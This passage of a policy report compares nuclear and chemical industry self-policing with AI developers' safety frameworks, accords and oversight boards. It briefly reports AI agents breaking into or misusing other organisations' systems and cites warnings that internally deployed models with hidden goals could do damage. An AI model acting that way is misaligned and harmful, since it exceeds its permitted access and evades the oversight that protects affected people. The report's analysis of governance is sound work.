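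Certification has worked better under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies which found that plants certified to the standard cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. The chemical industry modelled its own Responsible Care certificate on ISO 14001. One possible reason for the different results is that companies usually seek ISO 14001 certification by choice, whereas Responsible Care required certificates even from members that had no interest in improving.

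### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Every company that runs an American nuclear plant has belonged to INPO from the start. Judged by the six questions about control, INPO is almost entirely domesticated. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) shows that all 14 of its directors were executives of member companies. Members' dues provided most of its $81.6 million budget, and about a third of its technical staff were on loan from the industry. Members also help write the standards INPO applies to them.

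INPO's inspections are nevertheless demanding. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people, including staff from other operators, visits each plant. They watch the control-room crew handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and radiation protection, and judge whether managers put safety first. The team gives the company a written list of weaknesses, the company commits to specific remedies, and the next team checks whether they worked. INPO also monitors plants between visits. Its online system lets a company compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

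INPO's accreditation of operators' training programmes is more independent than the rest of its work. A separate board must accredit the programmes, and at most two of the board's five members may come from the utilities. The board can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

After each inspection, INPO grades the plant from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a substantially reduced safety margin. The team gives the grade to the company's chief executive in private. But chief executives must also meet to discuss the evaluations, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the other operators. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence more to this peer pressure than to penalties or public embarrassment. The chairman of one power company said he always knew what was happening at its nuclear plant but knew less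 about its coal plants.

If peer pressure fails, INPO can take its complaint to the company's board and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership. This escalation resembles the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member, but suspension would make it harder for a company to insure its plants. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads INPO's evaluations for problems that might make a plant uninsurable. It provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), so a company that lost its cover would have few other places to buy it. Trout's proposed mutual insurer would give AI developers a similar way to put pressure on one another.

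Unlike INPO, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, stations at least two inspectors at each one and can order a plant to close. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential but encourages companies to let NRC staff read them on site. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires a company to report, INPO must make sure the report reaches the NRC.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

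At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, this combination of peer pressure and regulation worked, but slowly. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, failed to fix them. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticized the company's managers to its board, and the president and chairman both left in 1988. The plant restarted the following year.

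INPO had recognised the decline more than two years before the shutdown, and its intervention with the board helped bring about a change of leadership. But its warnings had not been enough to reverse the decline while the plant was still running and earning money. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

The NRC is not always so strict. Workers at Peach Bottom were caught napping again in 2007, and Lochbaum (2018) complains in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* that the NRC treated them much more leniently for no apparent reason.

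Both layers of oversight failed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors suspected corrosion and prepared an emergency order to close the plant. Senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the owner's finances, according to a report by the NRC's inspector general described in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. When workers checked in February 2002, they found that leaking fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel.

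The corrosion had been spreading for years while INPO's teams regularly visited the plant. INPO later blamed the failure partly on the plant's safety culture, which its own evaluations are supposed to examine. INPO responded well afterwards. It sent every operator recommendations based on the case, checked that each plant had acted on them, and in 2003 began special inspections for this kind of leak.

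### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear plants became much safer and more reliable after 1979. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically about six times a year. INPO reported that by 2007 the typical plant produced over 91%, and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' radiation exposure and accident rates had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

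The political scientist Joseph Rees gives INPO much of the credit. His *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how badly the industry had run its plants before Three Mile Island and how INPO changed it. Interviews are good evidence of how managers responded to pressure from their peers, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without INPO. Researchers could compare members with non-members in the chemical industry, but not in the nuclear industry, because every operator joined INPO at about the same time.

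Regulation and engineering account for some of the improvement. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, when INPO was just getting started. NRC staff calculate in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that events with the potential to lead to a serious accident became about 60% less frequent between 2000 and 2024. They credit the industry's improvement partly to modified equipment, better maintenance and additional backup systems. INPO may have prompted some of these changes, but so may the NRC or plant owners.

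Owners also had a strong financial motive. Raising a plant's output from 63% to 91% of its capacity yields 44% more electricity from the same reactor, and preventing breakdowns improves both safety and profit. INPO can help prevent them by noticing patterns that the owner of one or two plants would miss. For example, serious failures of main generators doubled across the industry between 1999 and 2003. INPO began sending specialists to inspect generators in 2004, and by 2007 it reported that the problem had stopped getting worse.

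Davis-Besse was a harder test of INPO, because closing the plant to look for corrosion would have cost the owner money. INPO probably deserves substantial credit for bringing weak plants closer to the standard of good ones, but there is much less evidence that it could make a company give up profitable operation for safety.

### Why the results differed

Nuclear operators came much closer than chemical companies to meeting the five conditions for self-policing. The biggest difference was how much a company could lose. If a nuclear plant was badly run, its chief executive could lose the respect of the whole industry, its owner could lose its insurance, and the NRC could close the plant. A chemical company that ignored Responsible Care risked little more than embarrassment at a meeting.

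Independence alone does not explain how well these programmes worked. After 2005 Responsible Care used outside auditors, while INPO still relied on people from the industry. But INPO's inspectors examined how a plant ran, and a bad report could have serious consequences, whereas Responsible Care's auditors examined management systems, and a company could pass while polluting heavily. King has argued that effective programmes need both impartial checks and a threat from government or campaigners. The certification studies suggest that impartial checks achieve little on their own, at least when they do not cover the results that matter.

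Nuclear operators could also see one another's performance more easily than chemical companies could. They ran similar reactors, reported the same kinds of data and regularly inspected each other's plants. Chemical companies made thousands of different products, and their association mostly had to accept what they reported about themselves.

The public could check the chemical industry's self-policing more easily than the nuclear industry's. The law required chemical plants to publish their toxic releases, so King and Lenox could test the industry's claims. INPO publishes neither its grades nor its evaluations, and its members avoid using its documents in lawsuits. Confidentiality probably makes operators more candid, but people who live near a plant cannot learn its grade. Outsiders also cannot use the evaluations to judge whether INPO missed the warning signs at Davis-Besse or the owner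 ignored its advice. The public does not depend on INPO alone, because the NRC publishes its own ratings. For 2025, it placed five reactors in the second of its five categories and none lower.

Nuclear operators also had more reason to care about one another's mistakes. The title of Rees's book refers to their belief that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but many had other businesses to fall back on, and they could try to improve the industry's image without reducing its pollution. Government regulation also limited competition between nuclear utilities when they founded INPO, so they lost little by helping one another, but frontier AI developers have no such protection from competition.

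INPO's influence also depends on owners believing that the NRC will act if they ignore INPO's advice. Chemical companies had federal regulators as well, but the pollution code covered some chemicals that no regulation limited, so ignoring the code was often legal. In March 2026 the NRC cited the industry's improved performance when it voted for changes that form part of a 38% cut in its routine inspection hours, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). At least two inspectors will stay at each existing plant. But the inspections may be one reason the industry performed well, and INPO may find it harder to persuade a reluctant owner who expects less scrutiny from the NRC.

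## Safety rules that AI companies write for themselves

Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's INPO to inspect them against shared standards. Each leading developer publishes its own safety framework, applies it to its own models and can rewrite it. These frameworks have led companies to build safeguards they might otherwise have put off. But one of the most demanding promises was Anthropic's commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and the company dropped it before having to act on it.

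### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, an AI company promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The framework also describes how the company will test for each threshold. The company decides whether the test results meet the threshold, and it can amend any part of the framework.

Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. It says it chose "if-then" commitments because AI could quickly create risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Settling the response in advance also makes it harder for managers to lower the standard when a finished model is ready for release. Anthropic says the framework pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material about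 chemical and biological weapons.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter standard, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then pairs a measure of danger with a measure of protection. With invented numbers, the rule might be that once a model can answer half of a set of expert questions about making a pathogen, its filters must stop 99% of attempts to get such answers. If they stop only 95%, the company pauses. An outsider with access to the results could check whether the company had followed the rule. The thresholds companies actually use leave much more to their own judgement.

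### One threshold in practice

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. In the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, a test report published in September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

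Anthropic released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, released to the public, blocks certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions and was available to people and organisations that Anthropic had vetted.

In November Anthropic reported on the next model, Mythos 5.2. Participants used it on research problems, and graders marked their reports. The blogger Zvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached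 CB-2.

Zvi agrees with the conclusion but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. Without a stated cutoff, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still be judged below the threshold. Anthropic designed the exercise, interpreted the results and decided what they required. It had also revised the definition of the threshold for new weapons in May 2026, in the eighth version of the policy in less than three years.

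Frequent revision can be reasonable because the science changes quickly, but a company can also revise a rule that has become inconvenient. Anthropic publishes a record of its changes. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed some tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic didn't need approval from anyone outside the company to make them.

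### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

AI companies made their first major joint promises at the White House in July 2023, when seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight commitments. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments included having people inside and outside the company test models before release, publicly reporting what the models could do, and protecting the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft. They did not define which test results should stop a release.

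Anthropic published its safety framework first, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI later revised its framework to distinguish "High" capability, which requires safeguards before release, from "Critical" capability, which also requires them during development. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and tests for early signs that a model is approaching one.

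At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more signed later. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. By December 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks. The Seoul commitments carried no penalty for missing the publication deadline or ignoring a threshold.

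The American government's approach changed twice in 2026. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. By the end of September he was endorsing what he called corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As the National Law Review summarises it, each company should have four layers of control:

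1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

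The accord does not name any auditors or define what makes one qualified or independent. It sets no deadlines, test methods or penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits, and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. It also does not specify what the board committee must do about a serious problem. It leaves nearly all of the six questions about control to the company. The signatories did promise to meet regularly to agree on standards, so they may fill some of these gaps themselves.

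The newsletter AI Central argues that the accord requires almost nothing new, because every frontier developer already has safety staff, outside evaluations and some board oversight. The companies had also spent September asking for binding federal rules much stricter than the accord. This makes it less likely that they signed mainly to avoid a law, and more likely that anything stronger was politically impossible, as in Lyon's account.

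The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and AI Central suspects that the signatories would benefit from this, since smaller rivals would have to build safety departments that the signatories already have. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable because it likes the freedom to choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. But it points out that smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually bind them, and that a new developer could decline to sign.

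### How the promises score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, meaning they disclosed nothing that earned a point. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe, but customers and governments cannot tell these companies from careless ones.

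In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored the text of twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, supporting each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The low scores partly reflect a high standard, since the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier proposal that supplied the standard, and other experts might have weighted the criteria differently. To see what was already achievable, Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing framework on every criterion.

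| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the widest gap and should be among the easiest parts to improve, because a company can appoint a risk officer without any new science. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% as the only company to describe a similar post in detail, and three others scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The accord's second layer addresses this weakness directly, so it could add to most frameworks if the companies carry it out.

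The frameworks also leave many decisions for companies to make later. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most said that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, or would take them "as appropriate", which often makes it impossible to tell whether a company has broken its promise.

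These scores rate companies' written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

### When a promise becomes costly

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list that the company recommends to the whole industry.

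Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had found the thresholds much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models had arrived before longer studies ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so Anthropic could not count on governments to hold its competitors to the same standard. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models were probably beyond any single company. A RAND report on protecting model weights describes the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

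Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. An Anthropic executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The argument about competitors also explains why self-policing fails in the ten-firm example, and a pause by one company would do little to protect the public if a rival built the same model a few months later. Anthropic also deserves some credit for announcing the change before it had to act on the promise. But it already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause is most useful to the public when the company would rather continue.

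Anthropic replaced the pledge with public reports on the risks of its models and public safety goals. It publishes the reports every three to six months, and outside experts must review them in some circumstances. The goals are not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced in October that the company had met one of them almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons filters. Voluntary goals can therefore produce useful work, though Anthropic both chose this goal and judged whether it had met it.

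Critics see the change as part of a pattern. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin listed the lost pause commitment alongside Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its draft of a federal bill that would override parts of state law. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting California's AI safety law. Zvi accepts that these were large sacrifices. They are good evidence of what Anthropic's current leaders care about, but outsiders cannot use them to predict what the company will do next time, as they could with a binding promise.

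Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

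The exception makes some sense, because withholding dangerous help from OpenAI's customers may protect nobody if anyone can already get it from a rival's model. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and the least careful developer can affect everyone else's standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards.

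### A threshold that Anthropic has met

Anthropic's new policy sets a threshold for AI research, which covers AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet it, since twice as much work may not yield twice as much progress.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used confidential data, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's central estimate, which Zvi cites, was that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, though the factor could be as high as three.

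On 9 November Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Zvi objects that METR's estimate left Anthropic no basis for confidence even about Mythos 5.2. Because the estimate was so close to two, Anthropic could reach either answer by choosing whether to assess a model or a trend.

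The new policy did not commit Anthropic to pause at this point, but the company soon slowed down anyway. Shortly after the listing, Amodei announced that it would delay the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. The company moved dozens of employees to work on security, monitoring and safeguards, as HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. The delay is evidence that a company may restrain itself without a binding promise. But six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended pause, and Anthropic alone will decide whether its safeguards are ready in January.

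### How a voluntary promise can gain legal force

Some new laws require companies to publish frameworks and allow penalties for companies that break their own rules. In the United States, ordinary consumer-protection law may also apply, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. For example, no law required the six companies to promise outside audits, but a company that told customers about an audit it had never commissioned could be breaking the law.

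The FTC has used this power for years to enforce companies' privacy promises. For a first deception, it usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and it can seek large fines if the company breaks the order. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that settlement.

The Cato Institute thinks the accord could become enforceable in the same way. The FTC could cite the accord's closing statement, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which customers could reasonably take as a promise. But the FTC would still have to show that a company had misled customers. A company with a weak audit could reply that the accord never defined a good one. A company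 that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did in February, is also harder to accuse of deception than one that quietly breaks it.

Enforcement of this kind gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones. If a developer promises to block 99% of dangerous requests and blocks only 95%, it has clearly broken its promise. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to enforce. The law also focuses on consumers, but a dangerous model could harm many people who have never bought anything from its developer.

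The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry had begun weeks earlier, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into or misused other organisations' systems. On 14 October the agency sent each of the two companies a document demand of more than 50 pages. It covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC could use the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with their own records.

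On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that by 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic and no date for the testimony. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that the records show AI systems following instructions instead of acting on their own, which would make it harder for companies to blame the models.

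Ferguson also co-chairs the president's AI task force, and Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny. The Cato Institute worries that the accord's vagueness gives officials wide latitude to punish companies with little justification. Vague promises can therefore make a company vulnerable to a hostile government, while also making it hard for anyone else to hold the company to them.

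## Boards, trusts and committees set up by the company

A company that writes its own safety rules can ask someone other than its chief executive to enforce them. Some companies use a committee of directors, as the White House accord asks, and others have set up trusts or outside panels. These bodies have overturned individual decisions and exposed misleading statements. They have been much less effective when a decision threatened the company's business, because the company controlled their access to information and could often shut them down.

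### Four ways to check a chief executive

An internal audit team checks whether a company's methods for managing risk work. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that the team reports directly to the board and that senior managers cannot interfere with its work. For example, if the head of research told the board that a model was safe, the chief auditor could point out that the tests behind the claim were flawed. Directors need this second source of information because many work part-time and learn most of what they know from managers, whose careers may benefit from a quick release.

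A safety committee consists of directors, so it can use any powers the board delegates to it. A trust is separate from the board and elects some of the directors. An outside panel is not part of the company's legal structure and gets its powers from a charter or contract that the company has accepted. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though the details vary between companies.

| | Who appoints it | Who can remove its members | What information it gets | What it can decide |
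|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The board | The board | Internal records and interviews with staff | Nothing; it advises the board |
| Safety committee | The board | The board, or whoever elects the directors | Mostly reports from managers | Whatever the board delegates, such as delaying a release |
| Trust | The company at first, then the trustees | Depends on the trust agreement | Whatever the company agrees to send | Who sits on the board |
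| Outside panel | The company at first, sometimes the panel later | The company, unless the charter forbids it | Whatever the company agrees to send | Whatever the company has agreed to obey |

Internal audit is the most conventional of these. Schuett found that all the big technology companies seemed to have an internal audit team in 2023, but that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. In a survey of 51 experts, 86% agreed that these developers should have one. Schuett acknowledges that there is little evidence that internal audit has its supposed benefits, and that much depends on whether auditors are willing to find fault.

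### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta, then called Facebook, launched the Oversight Board in 2019 to hear disputes about which posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the Board, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. Meta cannot take this money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it decides whether to add more when the trust runs low.

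Meta chose the Board's first co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other original members. Meta also appoints the trustees. The Board now selects new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct, but not for how the member ruled on a case.

The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Its policy recommendations are advice, which Meta must answer in public but may reject. The Board used both powers after Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021. It upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not impose a penalty with no end date, and Facebook changed the suspension to two years. While preparing the ruling, the Board sent Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook refused to answer seven, including one on whether the design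 of its news feed had made Trump's posts more visible.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the Board's members, reports that the Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable figure, though it counts partly adopted recommendations as successes and gives minor changes the same weight as major ones. The recommendations matter more than the decisions, because users sent the Board more than a million appeals in 2022 alone and 200 decisions can directly help very few of them.

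### Cross-check and the changes of January 2025

Meta's cross-check programme gives posts by prominent users an extra review before the company removes them. A politician's post that breaks the rules can therefore stay up for days, when an ordinary user's would come down at once. Facebook did not mention the programme when it referred the Trump case to the Oversight Board. It disclosed it only after the Board asked whether the usual moderation process had applied to Trump's account, and later said that cross-check affected "a small number of decisions".

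In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal, using leaked documents, reported that Facebook's cross-check programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The Oversight Board complained publicly that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming" about the programme. Facebook admitted that its description of cross-check could mislead, and asked the Board to review the programme. In December 2022 the Board concluded that cross-check served Meta's business interests more than its human rights commitments, and made 32 recommendations. Meta adopted most of them at least in part, but refused to label the accounts that received special treatment.

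Meta's Oversight Board got the company to make real changes to its cross-check programme, but learned how large the programme was only through a leak. The Board's members had independent funding and secure jobs, but no way to search Meta's records.

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users, and loosen its rules on hateful speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. These were some of the most important changes to its content policies since the Board began work, but Meta did not ask the Board for an opinion first, and the charter did not require it to. In April the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and made a non-binding recommendation that it assess the effects on human rights.

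The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of academics and campaigners formed in 2020, argued that Meta's official Oversight Board distracted attention from the choices that did the most harm, such as how Meta's algorithms rank posts. The critics are right that Meta kept the largest decisions for itself. But the official Board has published reasons for its rulings and made Meta respond publicly, which few companies have allowed an outside body to do.

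### What its members recommend for AI

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create similar bodies, which would rule on whether particular decisions match a company's stated values. The members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. The bodies would have irrevocable funding and publish their reasoning. The company would have to respond publicly to their binding decisions and their advice.

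Yoshino and Lemos also argue that a company should not be able to change the standard it is judged by whenever that standard becomes inconvenient. The Oversight Board judges Meta partly by international human rights law, which Meta did not write and cannot amend. AI has no equally established outside standard for how much risk a developer may take, so a panel overseeing an AI company would probably start from the company's own safety framework. Anthropic has already changed its framework many times.

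The two members have an interest in recommending their own Board as a model, although they call it "far from perfect" and consider legislation necessary as well. Their evidence is also weaker for AI than for social media because the stakes for the company are so different. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, while a ruling that delayed a frontier model by three months could cost its developer billions of dollars and let competitors catch up. Meta's compliance with rulings about posts is therefore poor evidence that a developer would comply with a ruling like that. Meta can also restore or remove a post after the Board has spent weeks on the case, but a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

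### Google's ethics council

Google's experience shows how easily a company can abolish a panel that has no charter or money of its own. In March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would meet a few times a year to discuss the ethics of its AI work. Google chose the members and would not have to follow their advice.

Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against one member of the company's advisory council, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had advised on anything, and the council had no say in the decision. The employees objected to Google's choice of members, which they might have accepted more readily if someone else had made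 it.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI's board had far more power than Google's council. The company began as a nonprofit. It created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of that arm. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The new board hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm concluded that the directors had removed Altman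 because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products.

The crisis therefore does not clearly test whether a board can stop a dangerous model, but it does show that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive may give a board little power if the staff can leave together for a rival. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they expected to sell shares soon at a high price. The directors weakened their position by explaining so little, which gave employees and the public almost no reason to side with them.

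In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) considers OpenAI's new directors less worried about catastrophic risks than the old ones. Almost half of the company's safety researchers left after the board changed, though they may have had several reasons.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. In September it removed him and made the committee independent of management, under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. The committee can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with its concerns.

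When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that the committee would keep its power to halt a release. Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit company's. These commitments leave the committee less under OpenAI's control than it was, because the company would have to answer to public officials if it abolished the committee or took away its powers.

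The committee still has to find out about a problem before it can act. Caputo traced how warnings were passed on within OpenAI in 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to alert managers and the board. The board relied on this group to tell it when to overrule the chief executive, but the chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and nothing protected them from dismissal. If the team found a risk and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

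Such a chain can miss many dangers even when each step works fairly well. If, to use invented numbers, the testing team spots 80% of serious dangers, the advisory group passes on 80% of those, and managers explain 80% of those clearly enough for the board to act, the board learns of only about 51% of the dangers. An internal auditor with separate access to the test results who catches half of what the chain misses would raise the figure to about 76%, but one who reads only the managers' reports would add almost nothing.

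A power over releases can also come too late, because developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, often to speed up their own research. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that a model with hidden goals could do serious damage at this stage, and that companies may eventually keep some of their best models entirely to themselves. They propose a separate board to supervise internal use and a technical team to monitor it. Such a board would have the same weakness as a safety committee if the company chose its members and controlled what information it received, but it would at least examine models before a release decision was due.

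### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of its board. The trust has this power through a single special share that pays nothing, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its stock market listing. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance investors' interests against the company's mission and the interests of people it affects.

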